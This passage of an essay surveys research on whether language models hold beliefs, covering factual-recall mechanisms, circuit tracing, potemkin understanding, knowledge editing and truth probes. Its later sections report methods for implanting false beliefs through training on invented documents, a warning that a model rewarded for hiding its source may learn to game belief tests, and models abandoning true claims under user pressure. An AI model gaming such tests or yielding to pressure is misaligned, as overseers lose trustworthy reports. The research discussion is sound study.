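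The decisive activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, here "France". Besides self-attention, each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in these middle layers store facts. To check this, they tried to rewrite facts by changing MLPs at various layers, and the rewriting worked best in the middle layers.

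*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses an idealised example to explain how an MLP could store a fact. In the example, one unit becomes active when a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and another pushes the token's vector in the direction that stands for San Francisco. A large weight between the two units is enough to store the bridge's location, so whenever the text mentions the bridge, the MLP adds "in San Francisco" to the vector. Real models spread facts over many units, but the principle is the same.

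*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes the order in which this happens. First, MLPs add many facts about the subject to its vector, so the vector for "France" carries information about French cities, food and language, largely regardless of the question. The words "capital of" then affect the vector for the last token, "is", which the model uses to predict the next word. Finally, self-attention brings the requested item from "France" to "is", and the model writes "Paris".

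Geva and colleagues tested whether enrichment matters by replacing the enriched vectors with versions from earlier layers. Attention then extracted the right answer up to 50% less often. They also found that when attention made the right answer its top candidate, that answer had ranked, on average, only about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's vector favoured. So attention was selecting the answer to the question, not just passing on whatever was most prominent.

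Later work has kept these stages but suggests that the storage is much less tidy. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen models, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to recall a fact, such as that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. They gave some of the layers the vectors for Bill Gates instead of those for Merkel. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers for this fact.

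In the two models Hochman and colleagues tested, the answer was usually ready early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in one and layer 8 of 36 in the other. But producing it took several layers, often with unneeded layers in between. For about 80% of facts, they also found a different set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce the answer. They call it simplistic and misleading to say that particular MLP layers store particular facts. It is unclear whether models ever use the deeper layers in this way when nobody interferes with them.

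### "Capital of" as a map

If the vector for "France" already contains something about Paris, the words "capital of" may only have to pick it out. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations, a very simple calculation comes close to what the model does. A linear probe computes one weighted sum, but computing thousands of different ones gives a whole new vector. Hernandez and colleagues looked for a single set of weights W and offsets b that would work for every country:

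o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the country's vector partway through the model, and o is the vector from which the model predicts its answer. To estimate W, researchers measure how small changes in s would change o for a few example countries, then average the results. For France, the formula starts from the average o for the examples and adds the effect of the difference between France's s and their average s. The multiplier β strengthens this added effect. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that without β, the average o dominates and the formula gives much the same answer for every country.

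A map is "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the model, whether or not the answer is right. Rohweder and colleagues found that a map for capitals agreed with the model Olmo 3 7B 87.5% of the time, while a map for people's fathers agreed 7.5% of the time. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same examples that they scored. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found a similar failure for company chief executives. No linear method they tested matched the model GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could correctly name the chief executives of 69 companies. So a model can know facts of a certain kind without retrieving them through anything like a single linear map.

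Rohweder and colleagues attribute the difference to information already in a subject's vector. They used the neutral prompt "France is known for", substituting other names for France, and a related linear method to read off what the model was ready to output. Nothing in this procedure mentioned capitals, but the capital was among the top five results for 42% of the 24 countries. Across 28 relations, maps tended to be more faithful when this readout ranked the model's answers higher, with a correlation of 0.74. The map for capitals seems to work well because the model already associates a country's name with its capital.

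It is less clear that the map has anything to do with *being* a capital. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) took maps for many relations and applied each one to the examples for all the others. The maps for the gender people associate with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait each worked about equally well on the others' examples. A map from capital cities to their countries and a map from foods to their countries both extracted roughly "the country that goes with this". They conclude that linear maps extract coarse properties like this one, not distinct relations.

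A map from France to Paris might therefore extract only "the city that goes with this country". In Rohweder and colleagues' data, the neutral prompt brought up a country's largest city exactly as often as its capital. Researchers could again use Australia to test this, by checking whether a map estimated from countries like France and Italy gives Canberra or Sydney.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

We can learn more from questions that need two facts, because the model may have to work out something that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied such a question using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but a model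 could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

Individual units in a model's MLPs are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for the MLPs. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at any time. They interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that activated it. For the Dallas prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features strengthened one another, removed the minor connections and grouped related features by hand.

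In the graph, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas. Features for "capital" strengthen a group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the Texas features together promote "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

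The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They returned to the original prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", though the prompt still said "Dallas". They could swap in other places too, but some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, which may mean they fitted less naturally into this part of the computation.

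So Claude's answer depended on an intermediate step about Texas. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a memorised association helped produce the same answer.

The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so each graph includes "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. It can trace what happened to information about Dallas, but it can't explain why attention moved it where it did.

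Later work at Anthropic suggests that intermediate steps like this also occur beyond the Dallas example. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models have a special set of representations that they are ready to put into words. These can carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning and serve as inputs to many different computations.

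### A stored pair, an operation or a model of countries?

If a model had only stored "capital of France" together with "Paris", researchers couldn't change the relation without changing the country. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tried to change only the relation, using one prompt about the capital of France and another about the language of Japan. Agarwal replaced the activation at the last token of the France prompt with the one from the Japan prompt. The model should output "Japanese" if the new activation contained a finished answer, and "French" if it contained only the request for a language, which the model would then apply to France.

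Transplants in the middle layers usually produced "French", which changed the relation but kept the country. At the best layer in each of four models, 79% to 86% of transplants changed only the relation, and at most 11% copied the other prompt's answer. In later layers, transplants usually produced that answer, "Japanese". The relation began to control the last token 10 to 16 layers before the particular country did, even though information about the country was available at the country's own token from the start.

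These results and the California swap rule out a stored pair of words as the whole explanation. In the swap, a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced "Sacramento". The results are good evidence that the models apply the same operation to different places.

However, a general operation can still be a lookup in a database with a row for each country and a column for each kind of fact. The instruction "read the entry under 'capital'" works for every row, including new ones once they are filled in, and someone could follow it without knowing what a capital is. The stages of recall look rather like this, with enrichment filling in the row for France and the relation determining the column. It is hard to see how else a model could do it, since nothing about the name "France" implies that its capital is Paris.

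Christ and colleagues tested a compressed set of maps on held-out examples. The maps were right 42% of the time on average, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. But those examples were new only to the maps, and the language model might have read about them many times. To test whether the operation works for a country that is new to the model, researchers would have to teach a model about an invented country, then check whether the mechanism that retrieves "Paris" also retrieves the invented capital.

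A structured representation of countries should let a model use the same information to answer "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?" *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains why this is difficult for an ordinary language model. In "France's capital is Paris", the activation for "France" can't depend on the words after it, so the model stores the fact under France and forms no corresponding state for Paris. Training text gives the fact in both orders, so a model can probably answer both questions, but it may be relying on a separate entry for each.

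Facts that change over time provide some evidence of structure. Brazil's capital was Rio de Janeiro until 1960 and has been Brasília since. Beckmann and Queloz suggested that information about a year could suppress a model's usual answer, but knew of no test of this. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) has since found two routes by which four models answer questions that depend on the year. On one route, the year shifts the subject's vector towards the facts of that year. On the other, the last token uses the year directly to promote the right answer. Most questions used both routes, and their effects added up. The models were evidently selecting between competing facts, which a fixed link from "Brazil" to one city couldn't do, but two routes with additive effects don't amount to a single representation of Brazil in 1950.

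There is less evidence that models connect capitals with governments. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responded to texts about the state's law and government, but Lindsey and colleagues don't think this aspect mattered much to the answer. The clearest test of whether a language model represents this structure would be to change which city it treats as the capital, then ask it where the ministers work.

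### Which mechanisms would count as understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding and propose an internal mechanism for each.

The most basic kind of understanding is conceptual, in which a model connects the many ways a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different descriptions and languages, and in images. Only the bridge produced the feature's strongest responses. The feature also influenced what Claude wrote. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

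State-of-the-world understanding connects such features with facts that could have been otherwise, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France is an example of this kind of understanding.

Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that unifies many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a small model that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 − 113 is 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

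A model couldn't work out the capital of France in a similar way, because no rule determines capitals as addition determines sums. Christ and colleagues found a related contrast when they trained a system to produce linear maps for relations missing from its training data. It was 96% accurate for arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", but for relations between ordinary things it succeeded only when the training data contained a near-equivalent. Principled understanding of capitals would have to involve knowing what follows from a city being a capital, and none of these experiments looked for a mechanism of that kind.

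By Beckmann and Queloz's standards, a model that recalls "Paris" through the usual stages seems to have state-of-the-world understanding. But that kind of understanding is supposed to build on conceptual understanding, and there is less evidence that models have the concept of a capital than that they have concepts of Texas or the Golden Gate Bridge. Like Brandom, Beckmann and Queloz tie grasping a concept to connecting it with others, so a model with the concept of a capital should connect it with governments. The Dallas experiment found features for "capital" and features that promote the names of capitals, but it didn't establish that either kind was connected with seats of government. A model might therefore reliably connect France with Paris, and even have a general operation that retrieves "Paris", without the concept that would make this knowledge about capitals.

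Even a general mechanism may be only one part of a model, alongside unrelated shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz raise this problem themselves. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, one pathway leads from Jordan to basketball while another promotes sports in general.

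Finding a sound mechanism inside a model also doesn't guarantee that it will determine the answer, because worse mechanisms can override it. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when it had absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions", because other circuits responded to the content.

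In another study, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. This impaired the model's ability to recite text and answer questions from memory, but largely spared its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it had been given. If capitals are like other facts, a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France depends on rather specialised parts, even if a general operation retrieves it.

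Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too. Someone who remembers "Dallas, Austin" from a quiz can still understand what a state capital is. But Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice a bad shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation, whereas models seem to have little central control. This argument is more convincing for a single prediction, which is what the tracing experiments examine, than for a system that writes out its reasoning and can check one answer against another.

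Several routes to "Paris" needn't prevent a model from having one belief about the capital of France, since a person can remember the same fact from school and from a holiday. But the routes would have to agree. If a model's shortcut from Dallas led to Austin while its route through Texas led to Houston, it would be hard to say which city the model believed to be the capital of Texas.

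## Does a correct judgement come with the inferences that understanding requires?

Tracing a model's computation is slow, and outsiders can't do it for models whose parameters are secret. Asking the model more questions is easier. If it correctly judges "Paris is the capital of France" to be true, we can ask it what follows.

If Paris is the capital of France, it almost has to be in France. There are odd exceptions, such as Mafeking, a South African town from which Britain once governed what is now Botswana. But someone who saw no connection between being a country's capital and being in that country would hardly have the concept of a capital.

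A country can have more than one capital. South Africa has three, one for each branch of government. A capital also doesn't have to house the government. Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands because the Dutch constitution calls it that, even though the government sits in The Hague.

The last question is what would change if France moved its capital to Lyon. Ministries and embassies would probably follow, and reporters would stop writing "Paris" when they meant the French government. The Eiffel Tower would stay where it is, and Paris would still be the largest city in France. This question is the hardest to answer from memory because few people have written about moving the French government to Lyon, whereas many web pages explain the Dutch arrangement and a model could repeat what it had read there.

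Suppose a tester asks a model about 50 countries. The scores in this table are invented.

| Question about each country | Invented score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the capital? (one true and one false sentence) | 100 of 100 | 50 |
| Is the capital in the country? | 50 of 50 | 25 |
| Could the country have a second capital? | 25 of 50 | 25 |
| Must the government sit in the capital? | 25 of 50 | 25 |
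| Which of these four things would change if the capital moved? | 13 of 50 | 12 or 13 |

A model that had only stored 50 pairs of names could produce these scores. It would get every direct sentence right, and it could get the location right by answering "yes" whenever two names often occur together. It would guess on the other questions. Its chance of answering all of them correctly for a given country is ½ × ½ × ¼, or 1 in 16, so it would pass the whole set for about three countries out of 50.

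### Defining a word and using it

A tester could save time by asking the model what a capital is. This usually works with people, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. People misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the haiku wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one.

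Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every definition or example that is valid under that interpretation and 0 to the others. The correct interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any person whose f agrees with f\* on everything in S must have the correct interpretation. This need not hold for models, which may misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do. A model that agrees with f\* on all of S but not everywhere else has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham façades of Potemkin villages.

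To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the proportion of these questions that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. Guessing is right half the time in classification, so the researchers doubled the rate for that task so that guessing would give a rate of 1.

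The average rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Because of the doubling, 0.55 means the models misclassified roughly 27% of the examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at writing examples, with a rate of 0.23, and Qwen2-VL was worst, with 0.62.

Another test checked whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with only about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. But DeepSeek-R1 still got 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so a model can apply a concept consistently but incorrectly.

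This study's main weakness is that no people took the tests. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that nobody who understood the concepts would make mistakes like the ones they reproduce. That may be true of those mistakes, but some of the questions were hard. The psychology examples came from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases the posts displayed. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily disagree with an expert about a real post. Students also recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one.

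To address the worry about definitions, Mancoridis and colleagues also required some correct classifications before they counted a keystone as passed. This improved later performance only modestly. However, to count as understanding a concept, a model then had to answer ten more questions correctly, and even a person who was right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The formal definition also treats a careless slip as a misunderstanding, because it requires f to match f\* everywhere.

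Even so, slips alone cannot explain such a large gap between defining a word and using it. For models of that generation, a good definition was poor evidence that the model could apply the word. This makes sense if a definition is just another sentence a model can learn from text. Storing "A capital is the city where a country's government usually sits" alongside its 50 pairs of names would not by itself enable a model to use either.

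### Could a surgeon implant one belief?

A list of questions doesn't show whether a model's answers depend on one another, since the model might have learned each answer separately. Researchers can test this by changing one fact and seeing whether the other answers change too.

Dennett thought that nobody could give a person just one new belief. In Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*, he imagines a neurosurgeon who tries to wire in the belief that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. When you wake up and someone asks whether you have any siblings, you mention the brother. They then ask his name, which the implanted belief doesn't include.

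You might make up a name for your brother in Cleveland, and add that he drives a taxi and has two children. Dennett says the surgeon must then have wired in something that generates a whole range of beliefs. Or you might be astonished at what you had said, because you know that you are an only child. The supposed belief would then vanish as soon as you thought about it, so it was never a belief. If you kept insisting that you were an only child and also had a brother in Cleveland, Dennett would say that you were stuck on a sentence, like a parrot.

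Dennett concludes that beliefs come in systems. But the surgeon could produce the first outcome by wiring in only one thing. You already know that brothers have names and usually have jobs, and this knowledge could produce the rest of the story once the first sentence was in place. So one addition may be enough if the rest of the mind responds to it. Dennett's argument is more convincing against calling something a belief when nothing else in the mind responds to it.

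### Moving the capital of France

Researchers can perform a version of this operation on language models. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods that rewrite a fact by changing a model's parameters, including the one Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether the edited model repeated the new fact in different words and left unrelated facts alone. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether the model's answers reflected what followed from the new fact.

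If the edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should also say that Lyon is the capital of the French Republic. It should answer "the Rhône and the Saône" when asked which rivers meet in the capital of France, and "Lyon" when asked for the capital of the country where Marseille is. Its answer about the French currency should stay the same. Other tests concerned logical rules, such as that if Prince is someone's sibling, that person is Prince's sibling.

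Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that the model could answer before the edit. The editing methods still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across the models and sets of facts. Accuracy was above 86% when the question merely used another name for the same thing. On GPT-2, the smallest of the main models, accuracy was between 14% and 39% on questions that combined the new fact with another one.

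Later researchers disagree about which kind of question is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worst when they must combine facts, and that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical rules the greatest challenge. Cohen and colleagues' results for GPT-2 suggest that the answer depends on the editing method, because the method that was best at logical rules was worst at combining facts.

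Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the parameters alone and telling the model to imagine that the new fact was true. This beat the method of Meng and colleagues by more than 10 percentage points on one model and by 29 on another. So the models could often work out what would follow from a change, and much of the failure must have come from the editing. The failure therefore doesn't show that the models had no connected beliefs for an edit to spread through.

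The correct answer after an edit isn't always clear either. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples makes London the capital of France. The model could then say that London is in France, that a country's capital can be abroad, or that Britain has conquered France. To choose among these answers, a person who believed the new sentence would need to know how London had become the capital.

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described another failure, the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". A model trained only on the sentence "The capital of Marbate is Staakess" might then fail to name the country whose capital is Staakess. Models could usually reverse the fact when the original sentence was in the prompt, so the problem lay in how training stored it. This fits the evidence that an ordinary model stores facts under whichever name comes first.

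People also have trouble reversing what they have learned. A pupil who learns capitals from cards with the country on the front may hesitate when given the city, but we still think the pupil believes what is on the card. The reversal curse would count more heavily against a model if it rejected the reversed sentence when shown both versions, but Berglund and colleagues did not find this.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

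Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model believe something false. The simplest was to state the falsehood in the instructions that come before a conversation. The second was to edit the model's parameters directly, using a newer method than those in Cohen and colleagues' study. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the falsehood as true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the falsehood all the time.

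The researchers used 24 falsehoods, mostly in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F. As well as asking the model about cakes, they had it write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens get.

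Models that had read the falsehood in their instructions or been trained on the documents usually relied on it in these tasks. Directly edited models rarely did. The researchers also challenged the models, either by telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, or by having another model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only read the falsehood in their instructions often gave it up, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. A model that reasoned about cakes for up to about 1,200 tokens recalled that 350 °F was the common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

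Training was less effective at instilling falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents about a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it what was wrong with a passage stating the law, it could identify the law as the error. It would be misleading to say simply that this model believed the law or that it didn't.

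Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did so even for models that had only read the falsehood in their instructions, although those models soon gave it up under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on another model to tell implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

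The success of training on the documents fits Dennett's view fairly well. Each set of documents described a world in which the falsehood was true, with causes, consequences and supporting evidence, so the training implanted many connected claims. The editing methods, which were closer to writing one sentence in the brain, mostly failed.

A newer experiment makes the other reading of Dennett's story look possible too. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model on documents about different falsehoods, with each document preceded by its falsehood in a special tag. They then put a new falsehood in the tag and asked questions that depended on it. A response counted as showing belief only if the model relied on the falsehood and didn't mention the prompt. Responses met this standard 9% of the time before the training, 65% after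 training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after training on 10,000.

After this training, a single sentence was enough to change a model's answers on related questions. In one example, the model invented authorities to support its new fact and dismissed the truth as outdated, as Dennett's patient invents a name and a job for the brother in Cleveland. But the original model's 9% doesn't mean that it couldn't draw the inferences. In Sutradhar and Roger's other tests, when it went along with a falsehood, it almost always named its source. It took the sentence on somebody else's authority, as Sperber's Lisa takes her teacher's remark about millions of suns.

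The new beliefs were still shallower than those produced by training on thousands of documents about a single falsehood, in that the model abandoned them more often when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded a model for not mentioning the prompt, which brought its scores on some tests close to those of models trained on one falsehood. They warn that this reward makes the scores harder to trust, since the model may have learned to pass the tests for belief without believing anything more deeply.

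### Talking a model out of Madrid

People also hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five claims that they thought a model should be especially slow to give up, because so much else depends on them. These included that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The claim about Madrid was the least central of the five, but it is still tied to where Spain's government sits and to what maps and textbooks say.

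Each conversation began with a falsehood, such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which the model rejected. The user then put pressure on the model without offering any relevant evidence. The user appealed to friendship, argued that the model was only repeating its training data, or used its earlier concessions against it. A model counted as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

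All eight models from October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some accepted Barcelona after the user persuaded them that friends must trust each other. The researchers then tried eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some resisted every appeal to friendship but gave way to more philosophical arguments. The user argued that if a model can't check its training data from the outside, it has no right to reject any particular claim.

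Sokol and colleagues conclude that none of the five claims functioned as a core belief under these conditions. But their test was very demanding, since a model failed if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in even one of five conversations. They do not report how often each outcome occurred or how people would respond to the same messages.

The philosophical argument also has some merit, since even a person who grew up with books that put Spain's government in Barcelona would get the capital wrong. A philosophy student may admit to a sceptic that she can't prove that Madrid is the capital and still take the train to Madrid to see the parliament. We learn little about what she believes from her concession, because it doesn't change what she does.

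We would therefore learn more from what a model does after it concedes. We could ask it, in the same conversation, where to send a letter to the Spanish prime minister, and see whether it suggests Barcelona. In one of Sokol and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and then described how horizons and sunsets would work. It seems to have drawn inferences from a new belief, but as they point out, it could equally have been exploring a supposition. Ward and colleagues had earlier found that the truthfulness of a model's answers sometimes matches that of its previous answers in the same conversation, so one concession may make the next more likely whatever the model's parameters store.

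### Sixteen right answers in a row

Most of these models are now at least a generation behind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in the same family require the same skill. Each model attempted every question six times.

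On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

A single mistake lowers the consistency score sharply. The model tries each question six times, and its score for that question is the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. If all six are correct, the chance is 1. If five are correct, it is one in three, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries leave out the mistake. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions. So a model that made one mistake in 24 tries would have a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family and a consistency score of 33%.

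If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across the 18 models, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

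These mistakes mostly don't seem to come from missing concepts. When one of the 12 best models failed on a family of four questions, it usually missed only one. A model that couldn't count, for example, should have had trouble with all four. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, which matters a great deal for a robot but has very little bearing on whether a model has the concept of a capital. On families of questions without pictures, the nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97%.

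A smaller group of mistakes, 8% of the wrong answers, is more relevant to understanding. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle in which an important detail had been changed. A model that had memorised the explanation of Amsterdam and The Hague might make the same mistake if asked about an invented country with a different constitution.

### How much inconsistency is too much?

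People also got some of the questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues gave the first question in each family to four people and kept only the families where at least three of them answered correctly. Even in those families, only 90.8% of individual answers were right. On one of the discarded questions, three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. We wouldn't conclude from this that they had no beliefs about treaties. Each person answered each question only once, so we don't know how they would have done over sixteen answers.

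Kelly and colleagues chose easy questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had got wrong, so a model's score is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

But people and models tended to fail on different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. Although the recent models make far fewer mistakes, this difference supports the central idea of *Potemkin Understanding*, that a question which separates people who understand from people who don't may not do the same for models.

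To tell whether a model has a belief, we therefore need to look at which mistakes it makes and whether they persist, since the number of mistakes is a poor guide. If one in fifty of a model's answers is that Paris isn't in France, and the model corrects itself when asked again, the mistake is a slip. If it always judges "Paris is the capital of France" correctly but never does better than chance on questions about where Paris is, it is in much the same position as Mrs. T, who couldn't say whether the assassinated president was dead.

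Mistakes on the other questions about capitals would matter less. Plenty of adults think that a country can have only one capital, and many are surprised that the Dutch government isn't in Amsterdam. Their concept of a capital is incomplete, but they still believe that Paris is the capital of France. We should also credit a model with this belief if it fails only on these points and can use the sentence in other ways.

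Consistency has also been improving quickly. In 2024 Ward and colleagues found no clear trend in coherence across different models' answers. Larger models did somewhat better, but the most coherent was Claude Instant 1.2, one of Anthropic's lighter models. Kelly and colleagues' results show a much clearer improvement from older to newer versions of the same models.

| Model | Right on one try | All sixteen answers right |
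|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |

Some of this consistency depends on reasoning before answering. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon could reason, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. So a model may have to work out some of the connections between its answers each time it answers. People do this too. Hardly anyone has a stored opinion about what would happen to the embassies if France moved its capital to Lyon, but anyone who understands the sentence about Paris can work it out in a few seconds.

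## What may a researcher claim after finding a representation of truth?

Researchers who can see a model's activations can train a truth probe on them, using sentences the researchers have marked as true or false. If they had meant the "true" mark to stand for "believed by most people in the West" but had marked every sentence the same way, training would have produced the same probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that a probe may reflect such labelling choices rather than the model's own representations.

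Researchers find features without labels, but they still have to name them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers called "sycophancy" because it was active when the model was being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so the feature might mark a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept the model applies.

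### Three conditions for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests. A pattern of activations should carry information about a property, the model should use that information in its task, and the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

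A successful probe is enough to show that the activations carry information. Suppose half of the test sentences are true, so that anyone who hasn't seen the activations is uncertain by one bit about each sentence. Write Z for the truth value and h for the activation. The information that h carries about Z is the uncertainty that h removes:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is 1 bit, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so if the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about truth.

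To test whether a model uses information, a researcher erases it, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the model gets worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives the next word a 99% probability of being "is" and a 1% probability of being "are". If erasing the information about whether the subject is singular changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If it changes the answer to 99% "was", the intervention has damaged something else. Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers read an activation, so Harding requires the erasure to work against every plausible probe for the property.

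The test for error uses the opposite intervention. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation towards "noun". If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activation probably misrepresented the word.

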